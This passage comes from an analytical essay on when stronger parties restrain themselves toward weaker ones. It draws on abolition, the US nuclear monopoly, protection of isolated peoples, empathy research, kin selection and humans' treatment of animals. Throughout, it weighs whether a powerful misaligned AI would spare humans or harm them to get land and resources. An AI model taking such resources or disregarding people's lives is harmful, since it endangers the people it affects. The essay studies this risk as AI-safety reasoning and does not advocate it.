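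Britain could have kept both the slave trade and slavery going, and planters wanted it to. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the end of slavery in general rather than in Britain specifically. They think denying the role of Christian universalism in ending slavery would be ahistorical. Christian universalism is the belief that all people have equal standing before God because he made them all. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think people could have come to believe in equal moral worth without first believing in equal souls, but they do not think history went that way.

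On this account, human evolution was not enough to make people kind to strangers. That kindness also depended on a particular series of religious and cultural events acting on a particular kind of brain. A different species would have reacted differently to the same events, so people cannot simply raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen.

Religion mattered to the British abolition campaign, but it cannot alone explain why abolition came when it did. Quakers made up most of the committee that began the campaign in 1787, and William Wilberforce, its leader in Parliament, was an evangelical Christian. The campaign's emblem showed a kneeling African with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Yet Christian universalism was already very old. Paul III had proclaimed a version of it 270 years before the 1807 act, and the Church of England's own missionary society owned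 a slave plantation in Barbados until the 1830s.

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition cost Britain little because its sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher used trade figures in *Econocide* (1977) to argue that the slave colonies were still growing and valuable when Parliament acted. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a real gain, and abolition meets the definition of restraint much more clearly.

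Politics mattered too. A revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica, which began at Christmas 1831, made slavery look dangerous to maintain. The Reform Act of 1832 then weakened the planters' bloc in the House of Commons. In a 1999 study, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2% of national income a year and led to about 5,000 British deaths. They give much of the credit for the effort to religious voters whose support governments needed, but they think those voters cared more about cleansing a corrupt Britain than about a worldwide moral community.

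So religion was probably an important cause, but the British case does not show that abolition required it. Revolutionary France is a possible counterexample. Its government abolished slavery in 1794, when it was hostile to the Church and facing a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, though Napoleon restored slavery in much of the empire in 1802. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that French ideas of equality grew out of a Christian culture. To test that reply, we would need societies without a Christian background, but missionaries and empires had reached most of the world before anyone could make the comparison.

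### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until the Soviet test of August 1949. In August 1945 it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, President Harry Truman ordered his commanders to drop no more without his permission. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.

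The United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union to prevent it from building a bomb. Some people favoured such pressure, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons. In 1946 the government instead proposed a plan for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. When Soviet forces cut off the land routes to West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air for nearly a year. He sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but did not attack.

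Moral reluctance was only one reason for the United States to hold back. It had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender. The United States could do terrible damage, but only at great risk to its allies, so its atomic monopoly is a weaker example of a power imbalance than it first appears. It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from Truman's horror of the bomb and how much from the prospect of a long war.

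### Peoples whom governments leave alone

Brazil and India are far more powerful than the isolated peoples within their borders. These peoples have bows and spears but no allies. They cannot retaliate against a modern state, and no state needs their labor.

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials sought out isolated groups and tried to win them over with gifts, often because a road or ranch was planned nearby. Contact could be deadly even when the officials meant well. The government made peaceful contact with the Panará in 1973, while a highway was being built through their land. By 1975 disease had left only 79 of them alive, and officials flew the survivors to a reserve. In 1987 FUNAI, the government's agency for indigenous affairs, adopted a policy of avoiding contact unless a group's survival was in danger. It now tries to protect the land around isolated groups and keep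 outsiders off it. The largest concentration of these groups is in the Javari Valley, a reserve of about 85,000 square kilometres.

This land contains timber, gold and fish, so Brazil gives up economic gains by protecting it. Not all Brazilians go along with the policy. Gunmen working for ranchers are thought to have killed most members of one small group in Rondônia state, whose last survivor lived alone for more than 25 years. But FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, watched over him from a distance and kept a reserve around him until he died in 2022.

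The Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel, in India's Andaman Islands, probably number between 50 and 200. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, kidnapped an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon died, and he returned the children with presents. Indian anthropologists began leaving gifts on the beach in 1967 and had a few friendly meetings with the islanders in 1991, but the government ended the visits later that decade and now forbids outsiders to approach. When islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally in 2018, the authorities decided not to force a landing to recover his body.

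North Sentinel is a small island, so India gives up less by leaving the islanders alone than Brazil does. Still, Indian officials could easily have punished them for Chau's death, and chose not to.

Neither government fears the isolated peoples or expects to change places with them, so pity and norms are the most likely explanations. Outside opinion may also matter, since journalists, courts and campaigners can embarrass a government that lets such people die. This is a structural restraint that other parties impose on behalf of the weak. These restraints all appeared late. Earlier officials in both countries were just as human and had a similar advantage in power, but they did not leave isolated peoples alone.

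### The cases compared

Brazil's policy and the Moriori's care for their sick visitors support the first premise most clearly. British abolition also supports it if Drescher is right about the costs. No single protection separates the good outcomes from the bad ones. Being needed did not protect the peoples the Spaniards conquered, and Brazil leaves some peoples alone without needing them.

The table omits empathy because nobody measured it, although Las Casas and Truman both seem to have felt it. It also omits shared human nature, which was present in every case. The outcomes range from nursing to massacre, so shared human nature was not enough to ensure restraint, but it is still unclear whether restraint required it.

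| Case | Kinship between the sides | Norms protecting the weaker side | Need of the weaker side | Fear of retaliation or reversal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, 1519–72 | None at first, later through children and marriage | Treaties and Christian teaching, often ignored | High, for allies, tribute and labour | High during the wars, lower afterwards | Conquest and forced labour |
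| Moriori and the first Māori arrivals, 1835 | Distant common ancestry | Strong, from Nunuku's law | None | Some, since the visitors had guns | Food and nursing |
| Māori and Moriori, 1835–63 | Distant common ancestry | Weak | Some, for slave labour | Very low | Killing, then slavery |
| Spanish crown and Indians, 1537–51 | Some, through mixed families | Strong on paper | High, for tribute and labour | Mainly of revolt by colonists | Protective laws, poorly enforced |
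| Britain and enslaved Africans, 1807–38 | Some, seldom acknowledged | Growing | High among planters, disputed for Britain as a whole | Some, from slave revolts | Abolition, with payment to owners |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Little | Some, against using the bomb again | Low | High, from the Soviet army in Europe | No attack |
| Brazil and isolated peoples, since 1987 | Remote | Strong in policy | None | None | Official protection, with killings by intruders |
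| India and the Sentinelese, since the 1990s | Remote | Strong in law | None | None | Left alone |

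## Empathy

In ordinary speech, "empathy" can mean knowing what another person feels, feeling some of it oneself, or wanting to relieve it. Knowing what someone feels does not by itself stop a person from hurting them, since torturers need to understand pain just as nurses do. Feeling another's pain gives a person a reason not to cause it, but they can also escape the feeling by looking away. If they want to relieve the pain, they have a reason to act even when looking away would be easier.

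People can understand suffering without feeling much of it. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands touching affectionately or hurting each other. Brain regions that respond when people experience such contact firsthand responded less in the offenders. The gap shrank markedly when the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the videos. The offenders seemed able to share a feeling when asked, but they rarely did so unprompted, and there is seldom anyone present to prompt a person who is about to do harm.

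### Hume on resemblance

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), explains how knowing what someone feels might lead us to feel it too. We see someone's face or hear their voice and infer what they feel. At first we have only an idea of their feeling, which for Hume is a fainter version of the feeling itself. But we are always vividly aware of ourselves, and some of that vividness passes to whatever we connect with ourselves. If the connection is close enough, the idea becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling.

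Hume thought that sympathy depends largely on resemblance. He wrote that "nature has preserv'd a great resemblance among all human creatures", in mind as well as body, so we never notice a passion in others without finding some parallel to it in ourselves. Sympathy is easier still between people who share a country, language or character, or who live near each other, know each other or are related. As evidence, he points to men of good family who lose their money and move away to do menial work among strangers. He thinks they leave because contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both relatives and neighbours.

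Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the passing of feelings from one person to another. These feelings include hatred and resentment, so sympathy in this sense isn't the same as kindness. A soldier can catch his comrades' hatred of the enemy as well as the enemy's fear. If his comrades are nearer to him and more like him, he should catch the hatred more easily.

### The brain as its own template

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky expand on Soares's suggestion that people model other minds with the machinery of their own, and guess at how this ability evolved. Our ancestors lived among allies and rivals, and those who could tell a friend from a traitor did better. Other people's brains were too complicated to work out from scratch, but each ancestor had a similar brain. They therefore evolved the ability to pretend to be someone else, by running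 their own brain with the other person's wants and knowledge in place of their own. The pretence was never fully separate from their own feelings, which is why we wince when we see a rock land on someone's toe and imagine what is going on in his head.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a second accident then turned this into general kindness. Friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together because early humans needed allies before they could reason explicitly about alliances. A species that was better at mathematics when it began living in large groups might have evolved to care more about a relative who shared half its genes than about one who shared an eighth, and might never have felt kinship with anyone else.

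On their account, training an AI offers no such shortcut, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it can reuse. An AI has no toes or pain signals, so it can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about people from the outside, as things unlike itself. Just as a robot arm can work well without blood, an AI could become very good at predicting what people feel without having any similar feelings for those predictions to trigger.

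This is a good argument that predicting people does not require empathy, but a weaker one that training will never produce it. A model trained to predict people might come to use what it has learned about their motives in choosing its own actions. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the history of human empathy is probably more complicated than their account of it.

Other accounts of how empathy evolved rely less on resemblance. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert traces caring to animals that raise only a few young. Such parents must notice an infant's distress signals and work out what to do, and humans later extended this care to friends and even strangers. A parent can respond to a cry without imagining what it is like to be an infant.

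Byrnes thinks compassion comes from rewards built into the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he separates the parts of the brain that learn during a person's life from parts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose workings are specified by genes. These genetically specified parts make pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and he thinks they also contain the drives behind compassion and friendship. If he is right, learning to predict people would not make an AI compassionate, but its designers might be able to give it a similar reward. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that understanding how these drives work in humans could help with aligning AI.

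### Dictator games

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player money and lets him choose how much to pass to a second player, usually an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing about the decision. The game therefore measures giving without fear of reprisal. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average the dictators gave away about 28% of the money, and just over a third gave nothing.

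Some of this giving seems to come from fellow feeling. In a 1999 experiment, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear a little about them, while the recipients didn't know which dictator was theirs. Average giving rose to 52%, about twice what dictators gave when both sides were anonymous. But Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1994 that giving fell by about half when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, so many dictators also cared about how they looked.

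*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested what would happen if dictators could also take money. List gave each University of Maryland student $5 and each dictator another $5. In one version, dictators could only give from their extra money. In two others, they could also take $1 or $5 from the other student. In a fourth, the students first worked for half an hour to earn their money, $10 for dictators and $5 for the others.

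| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, all of it earned | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

A dictator who only wanted the other student to end up with a certain amount would have given the same sum whether or not he could also take money. List suggests that the available options change what counts as decent behaviour. Keeping all of his own money looks entirely selfish when a player can only give or keep, but restrained when he could have taken some of the other student's.

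Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, repeated the comparison online with 430 dictators from the Danish adult population. When dictators could also take money, the share who gave fell from 74% to 34%. The researchers wondered whether dictators had been unsure whose money it was, so they ran another version in which both players earned equal sums for the same work. The share who gave still fell, from 71% to 36%. Engel's meta-analysis had found no significant effect of a take option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this to how he had coded the relevant studies. When they corrected the coding, the option clearly reduced giving.

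The versions with taking are the better test of restraint, since the stronger player can take money without penalty. List's students took on average about half of what they could. The Danes took only about a fifth when nobody had earned the money. Both groups showed real restraint towards strangers, but empathy cannot explain all of it. In List's experiment, two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took when everyone had earned their money, yet a stranger minds losing $5 just as much whether or not he worked for it.

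People also seem to dislike taking itself. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments on games in which the dictator takes from the recipient instead of giving. Dictators left recipients 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% in the ordinary game. A dictator who cared only about the recipient's welfare would have left the same amount in both games.

### Whose pain people feel

Hume's theory predicts that people feel more for those who resemble them. In 2009 Xiaojing Xu and colleagues tested this with 17 Chinese and 16 white students in Beijing, who watched videos of faces while a needle or a cotton bud touched the cheek. The anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that is also active when people are in pain themselves, responded more strongly to the needle, but this response was weaker when the face belonged to the other racial group. If the scans are a fair measure of feeling,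 the students felt less empathy for the other group even though they rated the pain as equally intense for both.

Luis Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found the same racial difference in 2013. They also put their volunteers into mixed-race teams. The volunteers came to favour their own team, but whether a person in pain was a teammate made no significant difference to how their brains responded. So the racial difference doesn't depend only on whom people currently see as being on their side.

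An Italian experiment makes it doubtful that looks alone explain why people feel less empathy for other racial groups. In 2010 Alessio Avenanti and colleagues showed black and white volunteers a needle entering a hand and measured a faint response in the volunteers' own hand muscles. The volunteers responded to hands of their own colour but not to hands of the other group. They also responded to a hand coloured violet, so an unfamiliar appearance was not enough to suppress the response. The bias against the other racial group was larger in volunteers with stronger unconscious prejudice. Something the volunteers had learned about that group probably suppressed their empathy.

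These brain responses matter only if they affect behaviour. Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) had 16 football fans in Zurich watch other men receive painful shocks, and let them choose to take half of another man's pain themselves. In this very small sample, fans whose brains had responded more strongly to a fellow supporter's pain were more likely to share it.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning studied a far harsher test in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, took them to the Polish village of Józefów with orders to kill the Jewish women, children and old people there. Trapp, in tears, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted. Browning estimates that another 10–20% of those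 sent to shoot asked to stop or slipped away once the killing began. The rest continued until they had shot at least 1,500 people.

Many of the men felt revulsion, came back shaken and drank heavily. Their superiors responded by changing the work. In the following months the battalion mostly emptied ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the close-range shooting. Some of the men also became used to killing. By Browning's count, the battalion helped kill at least 83,000 people.

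The revulsion was mostly physical, and few of the men later described it as a moral objection. This explains why it did so little for the victims. A man who objects only to seeing a killing will be satisfied if it happens somewhere else.

Browning thinks many of the men kept shooting because refusing meant leaving an unpleasant job to their comrades and looking weak in front of them. Hume's account fits this well, since the comrades were close by and shared the shooter's language and way of life. It also fits the case of one policeman who talked to a mother and daughter he was about to shoot, learned that they were Germans from Kassel, and decided to take no further part. But his refusal probably did not save them, because other men were there to do the shooting.

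Browning relied on interrogations of 210 of the men, mostly from the 1960s. Men who faced possible prosecution had reason to exaggerate their distress, but also to deny that Trapp had given them a choice. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that most of the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. If so, they had less sympathy to overcome than Browning supposed, and the battalion is weaker evidence of how much cruelty sympathy can prevent.

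### Cruelty towards people recognised as human

In *Down Girl* (2018), the philosopher Kate Manne disputes the common explanation that people commit atrocities because they stop seeing their victims as human. She argues that seeing someone as human means seeing a possible friend, but also a possible rival, traitor or usurper. A rat cannot betray anyone, and nobody tries to humiliate one. People who degrade their victims or force them to beg seem to want a human response, so recognising a victim's humanity can be part of the motive for cruelty.

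Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found evidence for part of this view in five studies. People who attributed less thought and feeling to victims were more likely to support harming them for some benefit, as in sweatshop labour, but no more likely to support harming them as a punishment, as in the death penalty. In further studies, dehumanising descriptions of strangers made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not to punish them for immoral behaviour. The participants only answered questions about harm, most of it imaginary, so the results may not carry over to real violence.

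The studies suggest that dehumanisation makes violence easier when the aim is gain, because the attacker would otherwise feel that he was doing wrong. Colonists who wanted the Indians' labour had this motive, and so would an AI that harmed people only because they kept it from some resource. Empathy would help restrain such an AI if it had any. The cruelty Manne describes requires a wish to punish or humiliate, which the AI might also lack.

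### How much empathy restrained, and how much similarity it needed

People who report more empathy are less aggressive, but only slightly. David Vachon and colleagues (2014) combined 106 results and found a correlation of −0.11, which means that empathy accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in aggression. Questionnaires measure empathy poorly, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is, but a strong relationship should still have produced a larger correlation.

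Empathy also moves individuals, while sparing a whole people usually takes a policy. If a fifth of a firing squad refuses to shoot, the other four-fifths can still kill the victims. Empathy has much more effect when it moves the person giving the orders, as it may have when Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. So empathy was probably a modest restraint overall. It was stronger when a powerful person faced an identifiable victim and could help with little sacrifice, and weaker when comrades expected the person to do harm or someone else could do it out of sight.

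Empathy depends more on similarity under some definitions than others. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks. They led half of the students to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, and let some leave early while others had to keep watching. Among those who could leave, 91% of the students who thought Elaine was like them offered to take her place, compared with 18% of those who thought she was unlike them. Among those who had to keep watching, the figures were 82% and 64%. It seems that students who thought her different helped mainly to end their own discomfort, while those who thought her similar wanted her pain to stop.

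That experiment suggests that similarity is very important, but it had only 11 students in each group. Work by Batson's group in 2005 suggests that similarity is only one route to concern. Students felt more sympathy for an injured child or puppy than for an injured student like themselves, which fits Gilbert's view that caring began as care for the young. Infants may also want suffering to end, no matter who ends it. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when the infants helped someone and when they saw somebody else help, though this might only mean that the problem no longer held their attention.

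An observer with enough evidence can know what people feel without being like them. To share those feelings in the way Hume and Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the observer needs similar feelings of its own. In humans, wanting other people's suffering to end often grows out of shared feeling, but the want itself doesn't require a body like ours or a memory of pain. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI would lack the human shortcut by which learning to predict others also brought some concern for them.

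## Kinship, group membership and the species boundary

People also protect others because of their relationship with them. A mother will feed a son she is angry with, and a soldier may risk his life for a comrade he can't stand. Biologists have an exact theory of when family ties of this kind should evolve, and it gives very little reason to expect mercy between distant peoples.

### Hamilton's rule

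In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help a relative. The gene spreads if

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in surviving offspring. The remaining term, r, is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that they share a gene because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1/128 for third cousins.

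Suppose a woman gives away food during a famine, and as a result she raises one fewer child and the recipient raises three more. If the recipient is her sister, rB is 1.5, which is more than the one child she forgoes, so selection favours the gift. If the recipient is her cousin, rB is only 0.375, and selection opposes it. A third cousin would have to raise more than 128 extra children for selection to favour the gift.

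Restraint also reduces the fitness of whoever shows it, and r between members of distant groups is close to zero, so Hamilton's rule predicts almost no restraint between them. The Moriori, for example, shared distant ancestry with their invaders, but this did not save them. Because r measures how related two individuals are compared with the average in the population in which they compete, it can fall slightly below zero between rival peoples. Selection could then in principle favour harming the other side, if doing so reduced the attacker's own fitness little enough.

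The rule concerns which genes spread, not how people decide whom to help. People cannot see each other's genes, so they rely on cues to recognise kin. In 2007 Debra Lieberman and colleagues found that the longer people had lived with a sibling in childhood, the more favours they reported doing for that sibling. Such cues can also lead people to feel that someone unrelated is family.

### Making relatives of strangers

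If kinship restrained strong groups from harming distant ones, it must have done so mainly by turning some outsiders into family, most obviously through marriage. Seth Benzell and Kevin Cooke (2021) studied the family ties of European monarchs between 1495 and 1918. They found that when a relative who linked two rulers died for reasons unconnected with politics, wars between those rulers became more frequent and lasted longer. This is good evidence that marriage ties can restrain violence, though mostly between states that could fight back. Such ties did not always prevent war. George V of Britain was a first cousin of both the German emperor and the Russian tsar, yet Britain and Russia went to war with Germany in 1914.

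Adoption protected individual captives more than it protected the peoples they came from. In the seventeenth century, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) of north-eastern America raided their neighbours for captives to replace their own dead. Families adopted some captives, often giving them a dead relative's name, and tortured others to death. Adoption saved the captives whom families chose, but the wish for new relatives was also a reason for the raids.

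Calling people family is even easier than adopting them, and the strong can do it without accepting any duties. In 1829 President Andrew Jackson addressed the Creek people as their father and friend and urged them to move west of the Mississippi. The next year he signed the Indian Removal Act, and in 1836 the army began forcing the Creeks out.

An AI does not grow up in a household and cannot marry into a family. Calling it a child or a brother would restrain it only if training had made those words influence its choices.

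### How easily people take sides

People also favour others merely for belonging to the same group, even one with no history. In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues asked 64 boys from a Bristol school to estimate the number of dots in clusters. They then assigned the boys to groups at random, but told them that the groups were based on whether they had guessed too high or too low, or on how accurate they had been. Each boy divided small sums between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself any money. Most boys gave more to the member of their own group.

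A second experiment sorted 48 boys into two groups by a supposed preference for the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. In some choices, a boy could give his own group more points only by reducing its lead over the other group. The options ranged from 7 points for his own group and 1 for the other to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. Many boys accepted fewer points for their own group so that it would come out ahead.

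*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reports that researchers have since found the same bias across cultures and in young children. But people may show it partly because they expect favours in return. In 1993 David Karp and colleagues told some players that they would receive a fixed payment whatever anyone else did, and those players showed no favouritism.

The experiments could support either hope or fear about AI. If a coin toss can create a group, people and AI systems that work together might come to count as one group. But the boys already tended to take sides, and the experimenters only assigned them to groups. It is unclear whether an AI would have that tendency, or whether it would side with its users, other AIs or nobody.

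### Altruism and war

Hamilton's rule struggles to explain a soldier who dies for a nation of strangers. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed that generosity within groups evolved together with hostility between them. They simulated twenty groups of foragers with 26 members of a single generation in each. Every person was either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. An altruist paid a cost c to produce a benefit b, which all n members of the group shared, with

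b > c > b/n.

Each contribution helped the group but left the contributor worse off than a neighbour who did not contribute. Parochial people were also worse off than neighbours who were not parochial, because they missed out on the benefits of peaceful contact with other groups. Only people who were both willing to contribute and parochial would fight.

In the simulation, neither trait could establish itself alone, but they could spread together because groups with many fighters won wars and repopulated the losers' land. Most of the time, the population consisted either mostly of parochial altruists, with recurring wars, or mostly of tolerant people who contributed nothing to their own group, with rare wars.

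The model also assumes that unequal power leads to war, because evenly matched groups usually avoid damaging fights. The chance that a hostile meeting turns violent equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If half of one group and 30% of the other are fighters, the chance is 20%. A larger difference also means more deaths among the losers. In this example, a defeat would kill half of those on the losing side who had survived the fighting. Because the model assumes that power imbalances cause massacres, it cannot be evidence that they do.

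Critics have challenged both the history and the biology behind the model. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* notes that researchers sharply dispute whether early foragers were constantly at war. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions rival explanations of human cooperation, including the need to raise children and find food together. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, might still be right.

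Böhm and colleagues tested that version in five studies, with mixed results. Among 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs, people who were more generous towards fellow fans were more likely to pay to help their own side at the other's expense, and so were people who more strongly favoured fellow fans over the rivals. In Ethiopia, Nyangatom people living near hostile neighbours were more generous to their own people than those living several days' walk away, as the model predicts, but did not favour them over the enemy any more strongly. In an American sample, how strongly people favoured their own group depended on which group was the rival, which the model does not allow for.

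Hatred was also less common than the word "parochial" suggests. In about 94% of the 2,156 measurements in the five studies, people treated the groups equally or mildly favoured their own. But mild favouritism can do great harm if the favoured group decides what to do with someone else's land.

### Animals under human power

Human relations with animals are the closest historical case of a power imbalance without a fully shared nature. Other mammals feel pain and care for their young, but they cannot join human families on equal terms, argue about norms or take power from us.

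Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, surveyed 3,500 people online using photographs of 52 species, including plants and fungi. Each person saw 22 pairs. Some chose the organism whose feelings they could understand better, and others chose the one they would save if both were in danger of death. On the first question, people chose the highest-scoring species in 91% of the pairs it appeared in, and the lowest-scoring in 12%. Species scored lower the longer ago they shared an ancestor with humans, but the scores levelled off at around 600 million years.

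People's willingness to save a species followed a similar pattern, although they were unusually keen to save oaks and unusually willing to let ticks die. Miralles and colleagues suggest that people respond to visible features they share with an animal, such as a head with a face at the front. The survey cannot separate the effect of these features from that of ancestry, because close relatives usually look more like us. The response can also change. Ragusa (2025) reports in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees after learning how they live.

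Choosing between photographs is easy, but people act very differently when animals are useful to them. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. People treat many dogs as part of the household but kill about 1.5 billion pigs a year because pigs are worth more to them dead than alive. Evolutionary distance cannot explain this difference, since pigs are as closely related to us as dogs are.

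Wild animals suffer mostly because people want their land, though few of those people wish the animals any harm. The FAO estimates that the world lost 10.9 million hectares of forest a year to deforestation between 2015 and 2025, down from 17.6 million in the 1990s. Farming causes most deforestation. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species faced extinction, with changes in the use of land and sea the largest cause. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues calculated in 2023 that livestock outweigh wild land mammals by about thirty to one.

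Pets and protected species show that people can treat animals well despite having far more power. But American shelters killed about 600,000 unwanted dogs and cats in 2024. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga range recovered from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016, thanks to guards, vets and people's affection for them. Tourists also pay Rwanda $1,500 each to spend an hour with them. A species that lives on good farmland and doesn't attract this kind of affection has much poorer prospects.

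These are human choices, so they are weak evidence of what an AI would want, but they show that intelligence and power do not by themselves produce kindness.

### Why people might fare better than wild animals

Barnett accepts that people often kill wild animals because keeping them safe is expensive, but gives three reasons why AIs might treat humans better. Humans can negotiate, they may augment themselves, and AIs may develop norms protecting the less capable if they expect to be overtaken themselves.

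Barnett argues that people could still speak, plan, organise and make agreements even if their labour became almost worthless. This is a real difference from animals, because language makes people easier to spare. An engineer who wants to flood a valley can tell the villagers when to leave and ask what they would accept in return, but she can't do the same with the frogs.

Negotiation can reduce what a stronger party must give up to spare a weaker one, but this helps only if the stronger party has some reason to spare it. Suppose an AI would lose 100 units of whatever it values by sparing a village, and negotiation cuts this loss to 5. An AI that valued the villagers' lives at 10 units would now spare them. An AI that placed no value on their lives, and had nothing to gain or fear from them, would still not accept the loss of 5. Negotiation could therefore make a small amount of concern enough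 to protect the weaker party, but it cannot replace concern or bargaining power.

The human cases suggest the same thing. Atahualpa negotiated a ransom and paid it, but the Spanish executed him anyway. India protects the Sentinelese, though they have barely negotiated with it. Speech may even have made Atahualpa easier to trap, since Pizarro could not have lured him with promises of peace without being understood.

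Barnett's other reason is that people might keep up by adopting advanced technology or even uploading their minds to computers. Weaker human groups have tried to keep up by adopting the methods of stronger ones. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, Japan rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines, and it defeated Russia in 1905. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution in 1827, published a newspaper in their own script and won a case in the US Supreme Court in 1832. The army still drove them from their land in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died.

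Japan had several decades, its own government and an ocean between itself and the Western powers, while the Cherokee, who numbered about 16,000, were surrounded by a growing nation that wanted their land. Augmentation is therefore more promising if AI advances slowly enough for people to keep pace and if they can get the technology without the AI's permission. People who could not afford augmentation or did not want it would benefit less, and they would depend on the goodwill of augmented humans, who might at least remember being like them.

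Humans and AI could also form a closer union. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Bownds (2025) describes a proposal by Rainey and Hochberg that today's competition between cultures could give way to competition between combinations of cultures and AI. People would then have AIs on their own side as well as on their rivals'. Having AIs on their side might protect people from outsiders but would not guarantee them much say within their own combination.

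### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Barnett also thinks there would be less reason to harm people as their influence shrank. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today because they do not run governments. Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes a similar but broader argument from ecology in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* He thinks powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three relationships, none of them catastrophic.

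In mutualism, both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the monkeys. People could wipe out bees but need them to pollinate crops. In avoidance, fighting isn't worth the trouble, so a diver who meets a jellyfish usually swims away. In indifference, one side hardly notices the other, as with people and plankton. Brennan-Marquez grants that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for rainforest animals, but considers catastrophes a small share of all outcomes.

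He sees no reason for AI to change that share. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with them. An AI might want people to find rare orchids for it, or to teach it about emotion and art. Ants might do useful work for us in tight spaces if we could communicate with them, and communication could make that kind of trade possible between humans and AI.

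The argument counts many pairs of species that barely compete. The survival of plankton doesn't show that an animal is safe when its forest stands on good farmland, and a powerful AI might want the same land, energy and minerals as people do. Where humans and large animals did compete, the record is worse. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing over a tonne that lived 50,000 years ago, only 11 remain. Researchers still disagree about how much climate contributed, but many think human hunting was the main cause.

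The claim that ability leaves the balance unchanged also has a problem, because ability need not affect avoiding the other side and taking its land equally. Avoidance means giving up whatever land the other side occupies. A more capable AI could do more with that land, so it would give up more by leaving it alone, even as taking it became easier. This doesn't show that the AI would take the land, since it might find better resources elsewhere, perhaps in space.

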